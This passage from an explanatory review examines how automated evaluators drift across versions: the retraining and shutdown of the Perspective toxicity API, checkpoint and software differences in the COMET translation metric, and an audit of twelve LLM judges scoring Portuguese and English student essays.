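Pozzobon and colleagues call the mixed case incorrect, which is slightly too strong. If a single version scores every model's answers, the old labels select a fixed set of prompts, and ranking the models on that set is legitimate. But it is wrong to describe the result as behavior on prompts that the new version scores as toxic, or to compare it with results from a differently selected set. The selection also affects the ranking. According to the full table, text-curie-001 would rank about 27th instead of 23rd if the new version scored the prompts too.

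### Inherited results and trends over time

Researchers trying to make language models less toxic often copy the results of earlier methods from published papers instead of scoring them again. One such method, UDDIA, adjusts a model's word probabilities as it writes. Its main result was an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 percent, which is the highest score among 25 answers to each prompt, averaged over the prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same answers a few months after the paper's acceptance, they got 23.6 percent. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. Someone who then presented an exact copy of UDDIA as a new method could have claimed a 29 percent improvement over the original.

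The UDDIA paper had taken its baselines from a 2021 paper. Pozzobon and colleagues rescaled the results so that the least toxic of six methods was at 0 and the most toxic at 1. On this scale, rescoring moved UDDIA up by 0.11 and DAPT, which trains the model further on selected text, down by 0.15. The other four methods barely moved. The outdated baselines had therefore made UDDIA look somewhat better than it was.

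Social scientists who study changes in public language face a similar problem. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) found a rise when GPT-4.1 scored the texts but no trend with Perspective scores (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent confidence interval 0.97 to 1.03). The paper attributes the flat trend to retraining and Perspective's weaker coverage of languages other than English, and it uses the API only to compare parties within the same period and language. That restriction is sensible, but retraining can flatten a trend only if different versions scored texts from different years. If one version scored everything, the flat trend needs another explanation, such as the language coverage or errors in the GPT-4.1 scores.

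### Why Jigsaw retrained it

Early versions had serious errors. Jigsaw found in its own tests that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) cites studies that found the same problem, as well as a higher risk of false alarms for African American English. Insults also change, and a classifier that isn't updated with new slurs and coded expressions misses more abuse over time. The 2023 rescoring suggests that retraining helped with at least the identity-term errors, since the words "black," "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that went from toxic to non-toxic.

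How much bias remained is less clear. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) concludes that the API treated identity groups equally because its AUC was between 0.96 and 1.0 for every identity term tested. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Like Kendall's tau, it doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount, so harmless sentences that name one group could still cross the 0.5 cut-off more often than those that name another. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

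Freezing the classifier in 2020 would have made its scores comparable over time, but the classifier would still have rated the football club as toxic. Jigsaw could have avoided this choice by keeping old versions available under their own names alongside the new one. Researchers could then have used an old version to extend a series of measurements and the new version for current decisions.

### What rescoring can repair

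Pozzobon and colleagues ask providers to number their versions and announce every update. They advise researchers to publish their models' answers with the toxicity scores and the scoring date, and to rescore earlier methods' answers before comparing results. If the answers aren't available, readers should assume the scores are outdated. For benchmarks that keep adding models, the paper recommends that operators rescore a control set whenever they add one.

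Recording the query date helps but doesn't identify the API version. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) reported querying the API in June 2022 and warned that the output might change. A reader in 2023 could see that the scores were old but couldn't tell whether the API had been updated since, because Jigsaw had told users that it couldn't announce every update. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) went further and stored every raw response. Other researchers can use these responses to check its calculations, but they can't reproduce the scores once the version that produced them is no longer available.

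Rescoring works better because it puts all the texts on one scale, but it requires the original answers. Pozzobon and colleagues could only test methods whose answers were public or whose developers shared them. Rescoring 100,000 texts takes about 28 hours at the free limit of one query per second, though Jigsaw granted higher limits on request. The scores stay comparable only until the next update.

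### The end of the service

Rescoring will soon be impossible because Jigsaw is shutting down the API. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February 2026. It attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone toxicity tool.

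Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that the shutdown makes benchmarks based on its scores permanently irreproducible, and that researchers should own and govern the tools they measure with. The argument is strongest for benchmarks that are still adding models. Nobody can get Perspective scores for new models after December, so the existing rankings can stay online but can't take new entries. The shutdown changes less for older results than it seems to, because retraining had already made the 2020 scores impossible to reproduce. But researchers do lose the option of scoring the old texts again with a current version.

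To preserve some of this, the team scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and published the scores. Developers of a replacement classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ. But the archive has no scores for answers that future models will write. Its scores may also come from more than one version of the classifier. The scoring ran from May 22 to August 28, 2026, and the API gives no version number, so the researchers could only record the time of each query.

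The alternatives to Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, has weights that anyone can download and keep, but its training data come from Jigsaw's public competitions and it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but users call it by a name that always refers to the latest model, so OpenAI can replace the classifier without any change in the user's code. Hartmann and colleagues recommend reporting the scores of an open classifier with fixed weights alongside human labels, and they have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions. With those versions, researchers could score a new model's answers on the old scale, though the scores would still have the old classifier's known errors.

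## COMET, a translation metric with several versions

COMET is a popular family of learned metrics for machine translation. Its developers publish each trained version, or checkpoint, under its own name, whereas Jigsaw replaced Perspective's weights without changing its name. Anyone can download a COMET checkpoint and keep it, but scores from different papers still often don't match. Some researchers use different checkpoints or run the same checkpoint with different software, and others compare scores across languages that a single checkpoint scores on different scales.

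### Learning from human ratings

COMET builds on a language model pre-trained on text in many languages. The developers add an output layer that returns a single number, then train the model on translations that people have already rated. Each training example contains a source text s, a machine translation t, a human reference translation r and a human rating h. Training adjusts the model f to reduce the average of

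(f(s, t, r) − h)²

Most of the ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where people rate the output of competing systems. COMET scores one segment at a time, usually a sentence, and a system's score is the average of its segment scores over a test set. Some checkpoints leave out r so they can score translations that have no reference.

Training pulls the output toward h, so a checkpoint takes on the scale of the ratings it was trained on. In direct assessment, raters give each translation a score from 0 to 100. Under another protocol, MQM, they mark individual errors. A minor error generally subtracts 1 point and a major one 5, so a perfect translation scores 0 and all others score below 0. Developers can also standardize the ratings by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives every below-average translation a negative score. Unlike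 a reward model's zero point, COMET's is fixed by the training ratings, so it can differ between checkpoints.

### Five checkpoints, one set of translations

Marie (2022), in *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task*, scored 185 systems in 21 translation directions. With the default checkpoint of the time, wmt20-comet-da, the scores (multiplied by 100) ranged from −152.7 for a Livonian-to-English system to 104.9 for a Ukrainian-to-Czech one. Marie also scored the same translations with four newer checkpoints, and no system scored above 15.9 with any of them. Every Chinese-to-English system had a negative score with one of the four, wmt21-comet-da.

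Both checkpoints named here were trained on direct assessments, so the type of rating doesn't fully explain the gap. The newer one was trained on more data, and its developers may also have rescaled the ratings differently.

All five checkpoints nevertheless ranked the systems similarly, though the two that don't use a reference differed more from the rest. The checkpoints therefore differed mostly in zero point and scale, which doesn't affect rankings if one checkpoint scores every system. Marie concludes that absolute COMET scores are uninformative whichever checkpoint produces them. That is true of a score on its own, but a score of 15 from a known checkpoint is informative to a reader who knows what other systems scored on the same test.

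### The same weights under different software

Naming the checkpoint is not enough to reproduce a score. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored one system's translations with the same checkpoint, wmt22-comet-da, under two versions of the COMET software package. This checkpoint's scores normally lie between 0 and 1.

| Direction | Package 1.1.2 | Package 2.2.2 | Change |
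|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.796 | 0.837 | +0.041 |
| English to Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 | −0.049 |
| German to English | 0.851 | 0.855 | +0.004 |
| Chinese to English | 0.795 | 0.803 | +0.008 |

On a computer with Python 3.7, a discontinued version of the programming language, the standard installation command fetched the old COMET 1.1.2 package even when the user asked for the latest release.

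The German score rose and the Chinese score fell, so no single correction converts the old scores into the new ones. The test covered only one system, so we can't tell from it whether the old package would also have ranked systems differently.

COMET's scores can also change when users store the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Zouhar and colleagues found that halving the precision from 32 to 16 bits left the scores the same to three digits. Cutting it to 8 bits raised the average English-to-German score from 0.822 to 0.852, which would have looked like a slight improvement in the translations. But the share of system pairs that COMET put in the same order as human raters fell from 0.885 to 0.385, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

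### Why 0.85 differs between languages

The average human rating in COMET's training data varies widely by translation direction. In WMT data up to 2023, it was 0.84 for English to German, 0.57 for English to Kazakh and 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali. The competing systems were better in some directions than in others, but the raters also differed. An 85 from a Kazakh rater may not mean the same as an 85 from a German rater, so even a metric that predicted human ratings perfectly might not give comparable scores across languages.

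Training adds a further distortion. When a model can't tell exactly how good a translation is, the guess that minimizes the squared error lies closer to the average for similar examples, including those in the same language pair. As a simplified model, suppose that

score = 0.8 × quality + 0.2 × average rating for the language pair

where quality is the rating that ideal raters would give. A translation with a quality of 0.85 then scores 0.85 in German but only 0.79 in Kazakh. For a Kazakh translation to score 0.85, its quality would have to be 0.92. The slopes are equal and the intercepts differ, so scalar invariance fails between the two languages.

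Zouhar and colleagues tested whether the training ratings have this effect. They trained COMET models, each time removing the highest or lowest quarter of the ratings for one translation direction, and had every model score the same test translations.

| Ratings removed from training | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Lowest quarter, German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
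| Highest quarter, German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Lowest quarter, Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Highest quarter, Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

The score for the same Chinese translations varied by 0.038 depending on which Chinese ratings the model was trained on. Removing the lowest quarter of Chinese ratings also raised the German score by 0.013, and removing the highest quarter raised it by 0.002. Retraining COMET with new data for one language may therefore shift its scores for others.

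Other groupings are harder to notice than language. In another experiment, the researchers put the year of each WMT contest in front of the translations during training. Average ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. They then gave one set of test translations different year labels, and its average score rose from 0.737 with the label 2019 to 0.749 with the label 2021. Real translations carry no such label, but their subject or style could affect scores in the same way. A medical translation might score lower than an equally good news translation if the medical translations in the training data were worse.

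### Empty and wrong-language translations

COMET's training data consist mostly of genuine attempts at translation, so its scores for other output are poorly defined. An empty translation should get 0, but wmt22-comet-da gave empty lines an average of 0.335 for English to German and 0.392 for English to Chinese. Fluent sentences unrelated to the source scored 0.373 and 0.434. The practical bottom of the scale is therefore well above 0 and varies by language. If a system averaging 0.837 returned nothing for 5 percent of its German segments, its average would fall by about 0.025, compared with 0.042 if the empty lines were scored as 0.

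Output in the wrong language can be even harder to spot. When Zouhar and colleagues submitted Russian translations in place of Ukrainian ones, the average score fell only from 0.832 to 0.807. Chinese in place of Ukrainian scored 0.540, still far above the score for an empty line. The researchers recommend running a language-identification program and setting the score of empty or wrong-language output to 0 before averaging.

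This problem occurred in practice at WMT in 2025, where some systems wrote Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script or answered in a mixture of languages when asked for Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well metrics could identify translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86 percent and COMET-22 (the same wmt22-comet-da checkpoint) reached 42 percent. For Bhojpuri, the figures were 78 and 30 percent. COMET-22 scored this low even though its threshold was chosen afterwards to give it the best possible result.

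### How well COMET ranks systems

The case for COMET is that its users mostly want to know which of two systems translates better into a given language. Differences in scale between languages don't affect that comparison if both systems are scored with the same checkpoint, software setup and test set. On WMT 2023 data, wmt22-comet-da ranked system pairs the same way as human raters 93 percent of the time for English to Chinese, 90 percent for German to English, 89 percent for English to German and 72 percent for Chinese to English. Metrics of this kind have also agreed with human raters better than older formulas that count the words or characters a translation shares with the reference.

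The more recent results are weaker. WMT now measures agreement about systems mainly with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For each pair of systems, it computes a p-value for the difference between them, once from the human scores and once from the metric's, and then averages

1 − |p<sub>human</sub> − p<sub>metric</sub>|

over all pairs. A metric that is confident about a pair on which the human scores are undecided therefore loses some credit even if it picks the right winner. Perfect agreement gives 1. A control metric that saw only the source text, and so had no information about the translations, got 0.509 in 2025.

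The table compares COMET-22 with chrF, an untrained formula that counts shared character sequences, and with a strong language-model judge from each year. The 2026 figures are the official WMT results, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models.

| Metric | SPA in 2025, all systems | SPA in 2025, without metric-tuned systems | SPA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.862 |
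| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 0.924 |

COMET-22 has the same weights in both years, so the metric itself did not improve. The 2025 average covers 14 language pairs and the 2026 average covers eight priority directions, with different systems and texts, so scores can only be soundly compared within a column.

On individual segments, COMET-22 scored slightly below chrF in 2025 (0.539 against 0.554) and slightly above it in 2026 (0.610 against 0.601, on a different measure). Even so, according to Gowda (2026), COMET and MetricX, another learned metric, were the official quality metrics in WMT's 2026 contest for compressed translation models.

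The strength of the older formulas surprised Lavie and colleagues, who could not fully explain it. The 2025 texts were harder and longer than before, and the languages were more varied. Outdated training data does not seem to explain the result. COMET-22 learned largely from ratings from the 2017 to 2019 contests, but MetricX-25, which learned from ratings up to 2023, did no better, with an SPA of 0.711.

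Part of the explanation is that developers now tune translation systems against COMET. Some use it as a reward during training. Others use re-ranking, in which a system writes several translations and keeps the one a metric scores highest. Such a system gets a higher COMET score than an untuned system of equal quality, which is differential functioning between systems. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn of the same bias in their own metric-based ranking and give precedence to human evaluation. A fair ranking therefore requires a single checkpoint and language pair, but these are not enough. Developers who have tuned a system on COMET need another metric,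 or people, to judge the result.

### Reading a score difference

A difference between two COMET scores can be statistically significant without being large enough for people to notice. Lavie and colleagues estimated two cut-offs for COMET-22. A difference of 0.0041 has an 80 percent chance of being significant when the COMET scores are resampled, but it takes a difference of 0.017 to have an 80 percent chance that human raters' scores also differ significantly. A gain of 0.01 is therefore probably not due to the choice of test sentences, but it is weak evidence that people would prefer the new system. The English-to-German shift of 0.041 between software packages was more than twice the larger cut-off.

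These cut-offs apply only to scores on COMET-22's own scale. One entry in the 2025 contest, rankedCOMET, used the same checkpoint but replaced its scores with values based on their rank within each language pair. Its SPA was almost the same (0.716), but its cut-off for human significance was 0.057. The researchers pooled 14 language pairs to get each figure, so each is a rough guide for any single pair. They say the figures replace neither significance tests nor human evaluation.

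Averaging over languages brings back the problem of unequal scales. A system that scores 0.01 below its rival in nine translation directions and 0.10 above it in the tenth has the higher average. Zouhar and colleagues recommend also reporting the number of directions in which each system wins. This count compares scores only within a language, but it treats a small win the same as a large one.

### Reporting the full version

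Many papers leave out information needed to interpret their COMET scores. Zouhar and colleagues examined 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 that cited COMET and had an accessible PDF, and found that 50 of them, or 12 percent, reported COMET scores without naming the checkpoint. The share may be higher among papers that reported scores, since a paper can cite COMET without using it. Most papers also cited only the original 2020 publication, which describes none of the later checkpoints.

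The team released a small program, sacreCOMET, that produces a one-line signature such as

Python3.11.8|Comet2.2.2|fp32|unite-mup

The line lists the Python version, the COMET package version, the numerical precision (32 bits here) and the checkpoint. With this line and the original translations, another researcher can download the same weights and score a new system on the old scale. Users of Perspective could not do this after it was retrained.

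The signature does not record the reference translations, which also affect the score. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the official English-to-German references with paraphrases, COMET scores fell sharply, although the ranking of systems hardly changed (Kendall's tau of 0.98). Two papers with identical signatures can therefore report incomparable scores, so authors should also name the test set and references and say how they treated empty or wrong-language output.

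## Twelve judges and five version changes on the same student essays

COMET users can return to an old checkpoint because they can download its weights. But many general-purpose judge models run only on a provider's servers, and the provider decides how long each version stays available. *LLM Judges as Raters*, published in August 2026 by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, examines how much scores change between versions. Twelve judges, including five pairs of an older and a newer model, graded the same student essays.

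The 2,377 essays come from two public collections. The 977 in Portuguese are practice essays for ENEM, the exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. Graders give each essay 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies such as grammar and argument, for a total of up to 1,000. The other 1,400 are by American students and come from ASAP, a 2012 competition dataset in which two trained raters scored every essay. Each judge scored each essay three times at temperature 0.7. The whole audit took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

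Sunkavalli preregistered the study, which means writing down the hypotheses and success criteria before collecting data. The evidence for that timing is weaker than usual, because it comes from the author's own version history and the public copy went online only after data collection. Sunkavalli added the tests of repairs and monitoring after registration and labels them exploratory. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

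### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Exam boards have long had to separate the quality of an essay from the strictness of whoever marked it. Their standard tool extends the Rasch model, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, give in its basic form: the probability of a correct answer depends only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet version subtracts a term for everything else that could affect the score. For the essays it is

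ln(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − s − d − r − τ<sub>k</sub>

P<sub>k</sub> is the probability of a score in category k, for example 160 points, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of a score in the category below it, 120 points. θ is the quality of the essay, s is the severity of the judge, d is the difficulty of the competency, r is the effect of the repetition (first, second or third run), and τ<sub>k</sub> is the difficulty of the step from category k−1 to category k. The human scores set the zero point for severity.

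Suppose an essay has θ = 1, the step from 120 to 160 has τ = 0.5, and d and r are 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest judge, had a severity of 2.34, so the right-hand side is −1.84. If it gives the essay either 120 or 160, it chooses 160 about 14 percent of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge with a severity of −0.38, the figure is 71 percent.

Unlike the graded response model, this one has no slope, so it assumes that all judges separate good essays from bad ones equally well. It also assumes that a judge's five marks for an essay are independent once the model has accounted for quality and severity. The marks were much more alike than this assumption allows, probably because a judge's overall impression affects each mark when it gives all five in one answer. Educational researchers call this a halo effect. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate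 call, the leftover correlation between their marks fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

Because the statistical model fit poorly, Sunkavalli checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages. Exam boards need the model because each human rater marks only some of the essays, and a rater who happened to get weak ones would look strict. Here every judge scored every essay, so the averages are comparable, and ranking the judges by average gives the same order as the model.

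### Severity and correlation

On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. The 219-point difference comes to 44 points per competency, more than one step on the scale. Yet the correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, and the strictest judge's correlation (0.53) was slightly higher than the most lenient judge's (0.50). A team that selected its judge by correlation could not have told whether it was strict or lenient.

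On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge was 15 to 33 percent of the scale, depending on the essay set. The two trained human raters differed by at most 1 percent. Eleven judges naturally span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the humans'.

Which judges are strict depends partly on the prompt. A reworded Portuguese rubric left the order of the judges almost unchanged (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but a reworded English rubric changed it considerably (0.56). Temperature made little difference to severity. At temperature 0, no judge's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

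### Essay, judge and repetition

Sunkavalli split the variance of the Portuguese scores by source to compare the size of these effects. The last column of the table gives the square root of each source's variance, which is the typical size of its effect in points.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 3.5% | 29 |
| Essay, within a topic | 56.7% | 117 |
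| Judge | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge by topic | 1.0% | 16 |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repetition | 7.8% | 43 |

The judge row measures how much the judges differ in severity. The judge-by-essay row covers cases where a judge scores a particular essay higher or lower than the judge's general severity would predict, so it includes changes in the order of the essays from one judge to another. The repetition row is the noise between runs, and it is the only row that averaging over runs reduces. Sunkavalli selected essays from across the range of human scores, and a different mix would change the shares, including the essay row's.

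### The five version changes

The table shows how each pair of versions scored the same Portuguese essays. Weighted kappa measures how closely each judge's marks for the five competencies agree with the human marks.

| Version change | Shift in average score | Distance from human average | Weighted kappa | 90% interval for change in kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | −101 to −56 | 0.32 to 0.36 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
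| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −56 to −189 | 0.36 to 0.25 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −127 to −147 | 0.36 to 0.35 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 to −23 | 0.18 to 0.33 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30 to −40 | 0.38 to 0.38 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts are larger than chance would produce. The test randomly flips the sign of the difference between the two versions' scores on each essay, as if the versions were interchangeable, and records the largest average shift among the five pairs. It repeats this many times to find the size that the largest shift exceeds only 1 percent of the time. All five real shifts exceeded that size. They went in different directions, even within one company's models. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next.

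Sunkavalli had predicted that these changes would go unnoticed because kappa would stay within 0.02 even as severity shifted. That prediction failed, as kappa clearly moved in four of the five cases. A team that tracked kappa against human scores would have had a warning.

The third column may explain why the fifth case differs. Kappa rose when the new version's average moved closer to the human average and fell when it moved away. Llama's average went from 30 points above the human average to 40 below, about the same distance, and its kappa barely changed. A team that watched only kappa could have missed this 71-point drop. Correlation would not have revealed these shifts, since it stayed level or rose slightly in all five cases, including when Sonnet 4.6 became 133 points stricter.

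A shift measured on one dataset may not apply to another. On the English essays, Sonnet 4.6 was more lenient than Sonnet 4.5 by about 3 percent of the scale on average. Adding 13 percent to Sonnet 4.6's scores would have canceled the shift on the Portuguese essays but made the two versions less comparable on the English ones. This difference may be due to the rubric rather than the language, because the English rubric had one overall score instead of five. Asking for a single score on the Portuguese essays also changed how strict the judges were, in some cases by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores.

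All the judges ran on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, so a shift in scores could come from the platform's software as well as from the model's weights. The same versions might behave differently elsewhere. The paper's conclusion warns of unannounced changes, but the two models in each pair have different names, so users could see that they were switching, which makes the problem milder than the one Perspective's users had.

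Every judge also scored 12 fixed essays at temperature 0 at intervals during the study, to detect whether a model had changed while its name stayed the same. In one of these checks, Sonnet 4 returned no scores for any of the 12 essays because, between the Portuguese and English rounds, the provider had classed it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. It therefore has no English scores. Its only complete check took place less than three minutes before it scored its last Portuguese essay, so no check confirms that the same model was running at the start. The +45 in the table depends on this judge.

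### Choosing between judges

Large differences in severity might also lead a team to choose the wrong judge. An offset from the human scores lowers kappa, so a judge that orders essays well but marks harshly could rank below one that orders them less well but is about as strict as the humans. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the Portuguese essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa with and without the correction.

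Correcting for severity made sixteen pairs of judges swap places in the ranking by agreement with people, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 in kappa. To count as significant, it had to exceed 0.107, the value that the largest reversal stayed below in 95 percent of trials with random corrections. So there is no evidence that the correction changes which judge agrees best with people. However, the test was weak because it could only detect a reversal more than half as large as the range of the twelve judges' kappas, which run from 0.18 to 0.38. The test also ranked judges, so it doesn't show that two judges would rank students, or competing chatbots, in the same order.

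### Calibration on 100 human-scored essays

The simplest way to correct a strict judge is to have people score some essays, calculate the judge's average offset from the human scores, and subtract it from all later scores. Sunkavalli tried this 200 times with different essays and measured the error on 400 others. The error is the root mean square difference from the human scores, averaged over the twelve judges.

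| Correction | Human-scored essays | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant offset | 10 | 167 |
| Constant offset | 30 | 162 |
| Constant offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten essays. The reason is that a judge's error has two parts:

error² = offset² + spread²

where the spread is how much the judge's difference from the human scores varies around its average. Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 243 and an offset of 189, which leaves a spread of 153. A constant correction can remove the whole offset but none of the spread. With n human-scored essays, the estimate of the offset is itself slightly wrong, and the expected error is about

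spread × √(1 + 1/n)

With an average spread of 159.5, this gives 167, 162 and 160 for the three sample sizes, matching the table. Using a thousand essays would reduce the error by less than one more point. Correction would take Sonnet 4.6 from the largest error of the twelve judges to the smallest, but would lower Llama 3.3's error only from 183 to about 181.

Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 points and applied it to Nova Lite, whose scores averaged 148 points below the human scores. Without correction, 56 percent of all essays passed according to the humans but failed according to Nova Lite, and 1 percent did the reverse. After calibration on 100 essays, the wrongful fails dropped to 10 percent and the wrongful passes rose to 16 percent, because the correction raises every score by the same amount, including the scores of essays that should fail. If Nova Lite's remaining errors are roughly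 bell-shaped, with a spread of 157 points, an essay that should score 560 still has about a 40 percent chance of passing.

Calibration helps averages much more than individual scores, because errors on individual essays largely cancel. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students would seem 133 points worse on average. Calibrating both versions on 100 essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in either direction in 95 percent of the trials.

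### Why an error of 160 points remains

Sunkavalli attributes the remaining error to disagreements specific to each judge, but the variance table suggests that these account for only a small part of it. The judge-by-essay effect is typically 59 points, and the noise left after three runs is about 25. Combined with the small judge-by-topic effect, they produce an error of about 66 points (the square root of the summed squares). If the total error is 160 points, roughly five-sixths of the squared error is common to the judges. Either the judges all score the essays differently from the human graders in similar ways, or the human scores are unreliable.

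There are good reasons to doubt the Portuguese human scores. Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura (2021), in *Essay-BR*, took the essays and scores from two websites where students practice for the ENEM exam, and converted the scores to the exam's scale. In the official exam, at least two people grade each essay, and a third grades it if they disagree too much. But the collection has only one set of scores per essay and doesn't identify the grader. Silveira, Barbosa and Mauá (2024), in *A New Benchmark for Automatic Essay Scoring in Portuguese*, also found graders' comments left in the middle of some essays, which a judge could notice.

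Silveira and colleagues had two experienced graders independently rescore 386 essays from the smaller of the two websites. Measured in the same way as the judges' error, the graders differed from the website's scores by 238 and 264 points, but from each other by only 128. The judges' errors of 160 to 191 points seem less alarming by comparison, although the essays were different and the other website may have better graders. If the two experienced graders made independent errors of equal size, each was off by about 91 points, so even a perfect judge would appear to have an error of about 91 points when compared with either of them.

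The same judges can agree much more closely with human scores when those scores are better. Cong and colleagues fitted many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Quality estimates from seven judge models had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those from a mixed panel of three experts and five crowdworkers, and 0.69 with those from the experts alone. On the English essays, the best judges correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while a second trained rater correlated with the first at 0.62 to 0.77. The best judge had a smaller error than the second rater on only one of the four essay sets, so poor reference scores can't fully explain why judges disagree with humans.

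Cong and colleagues also found evidence that judges and people have trouble with different texts. After accounting for severity and quality, they measured the gap between each summary's ratings and the ratings their statistical model predicted. The size of the gap for human ratings was almost unrelated to its size for judge ratings (rank correlation of 0.09). Judges had the most trouble with factual consistency, which requires checking the summary against its source. A correction based only on the score can't fix errors that are specific to certain texts, because it adjusts all essays with the same score in the same way.

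### When severity depends on quality

A constant correction also works only if a judge is equally strict with good and bad essays. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Across all essays, they averaged 88 points below the human scores. Adding 88 points to every score would leave the weakest essays 150 points too high on average and the strongest 128 points too low.

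These figures exaggerate the problem. An essay with a very high human score probably deserves a little less, since the grader's errors are more likely to have raised the score than lowered it. A second, independent rater would therefore tend to give it a lower score, even if equally strict. To avoid this regression to the mean, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater. In two of the four sets, every judge was still relatively stricter with better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, which had long narratives, showed the reverse. A team therefore needs to check for this pattern on its own kind of text.

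More flexible corrections have their own costs. Percentile matching gives the essay at a judge's 90th percentile the score at the humans' 90th percentile, which restores the full range of scores. It had an error of 178, however, and Sunkavalli attributes this to fitting 100 essays too closely. But more essays might not help. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the average correlation with the judges is about 0.515. If two sets of scores have equal averages and equal spreads, their error is

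180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) ≈ 177

Stretching the judge's scores to the human range also enlarges its mistakes. The straight-line correction has an error of 154, which is what least-squares regression would give at this correlation, but regression achieves this by pulling scores toward the average, which lowers the best essays' scores even further. The choice depends on whether the team cares more about the typical error or about the students with the highest and lowest scores.

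### Rescoring old essays

Exam boards routinely check for such shifts in human raters, whose standards can also drift from year to year. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, does this in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks American students' performance over decades. In what it calls trend scoring, current raters rescore answers that previous raters scored in an earlier assessment. Since the answers are the same, a different average score means that the raters have changed. A second rater also rescores some of the current year's answers to show how much two raters disagree within the same year.

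NCES's *t statistics*, last updated in 2009, gives the rule for when to act:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √N)

where N is the number of rescored answers. If t was above 1.5 or below −1.5, the raters had to stop until their supervisors had found a remedy, which was usually discussion or retraining. By NCES's own estimate, this rule stopped scoring unnecessarily about 15 percent of the time. Agreement has to hold up too. NCES's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency* expects exact agreement between the years to be within 8 percentage points of the earlier agreement for short scales and within 10 for longer ones. When the writing test moved to computers in 2011, the agency started a new scale instead of continuing the old one.

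Human drift can be small compared with the judges' shifts. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a 2019 journal study in which drift changed students' final scores by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. The company's business is scoring tests, so it has an interest in this result. Final test scores also combine many questions, so drifts in opposite directions can cancel, whereas a single judge that becomes stricter affects every essay it scores.

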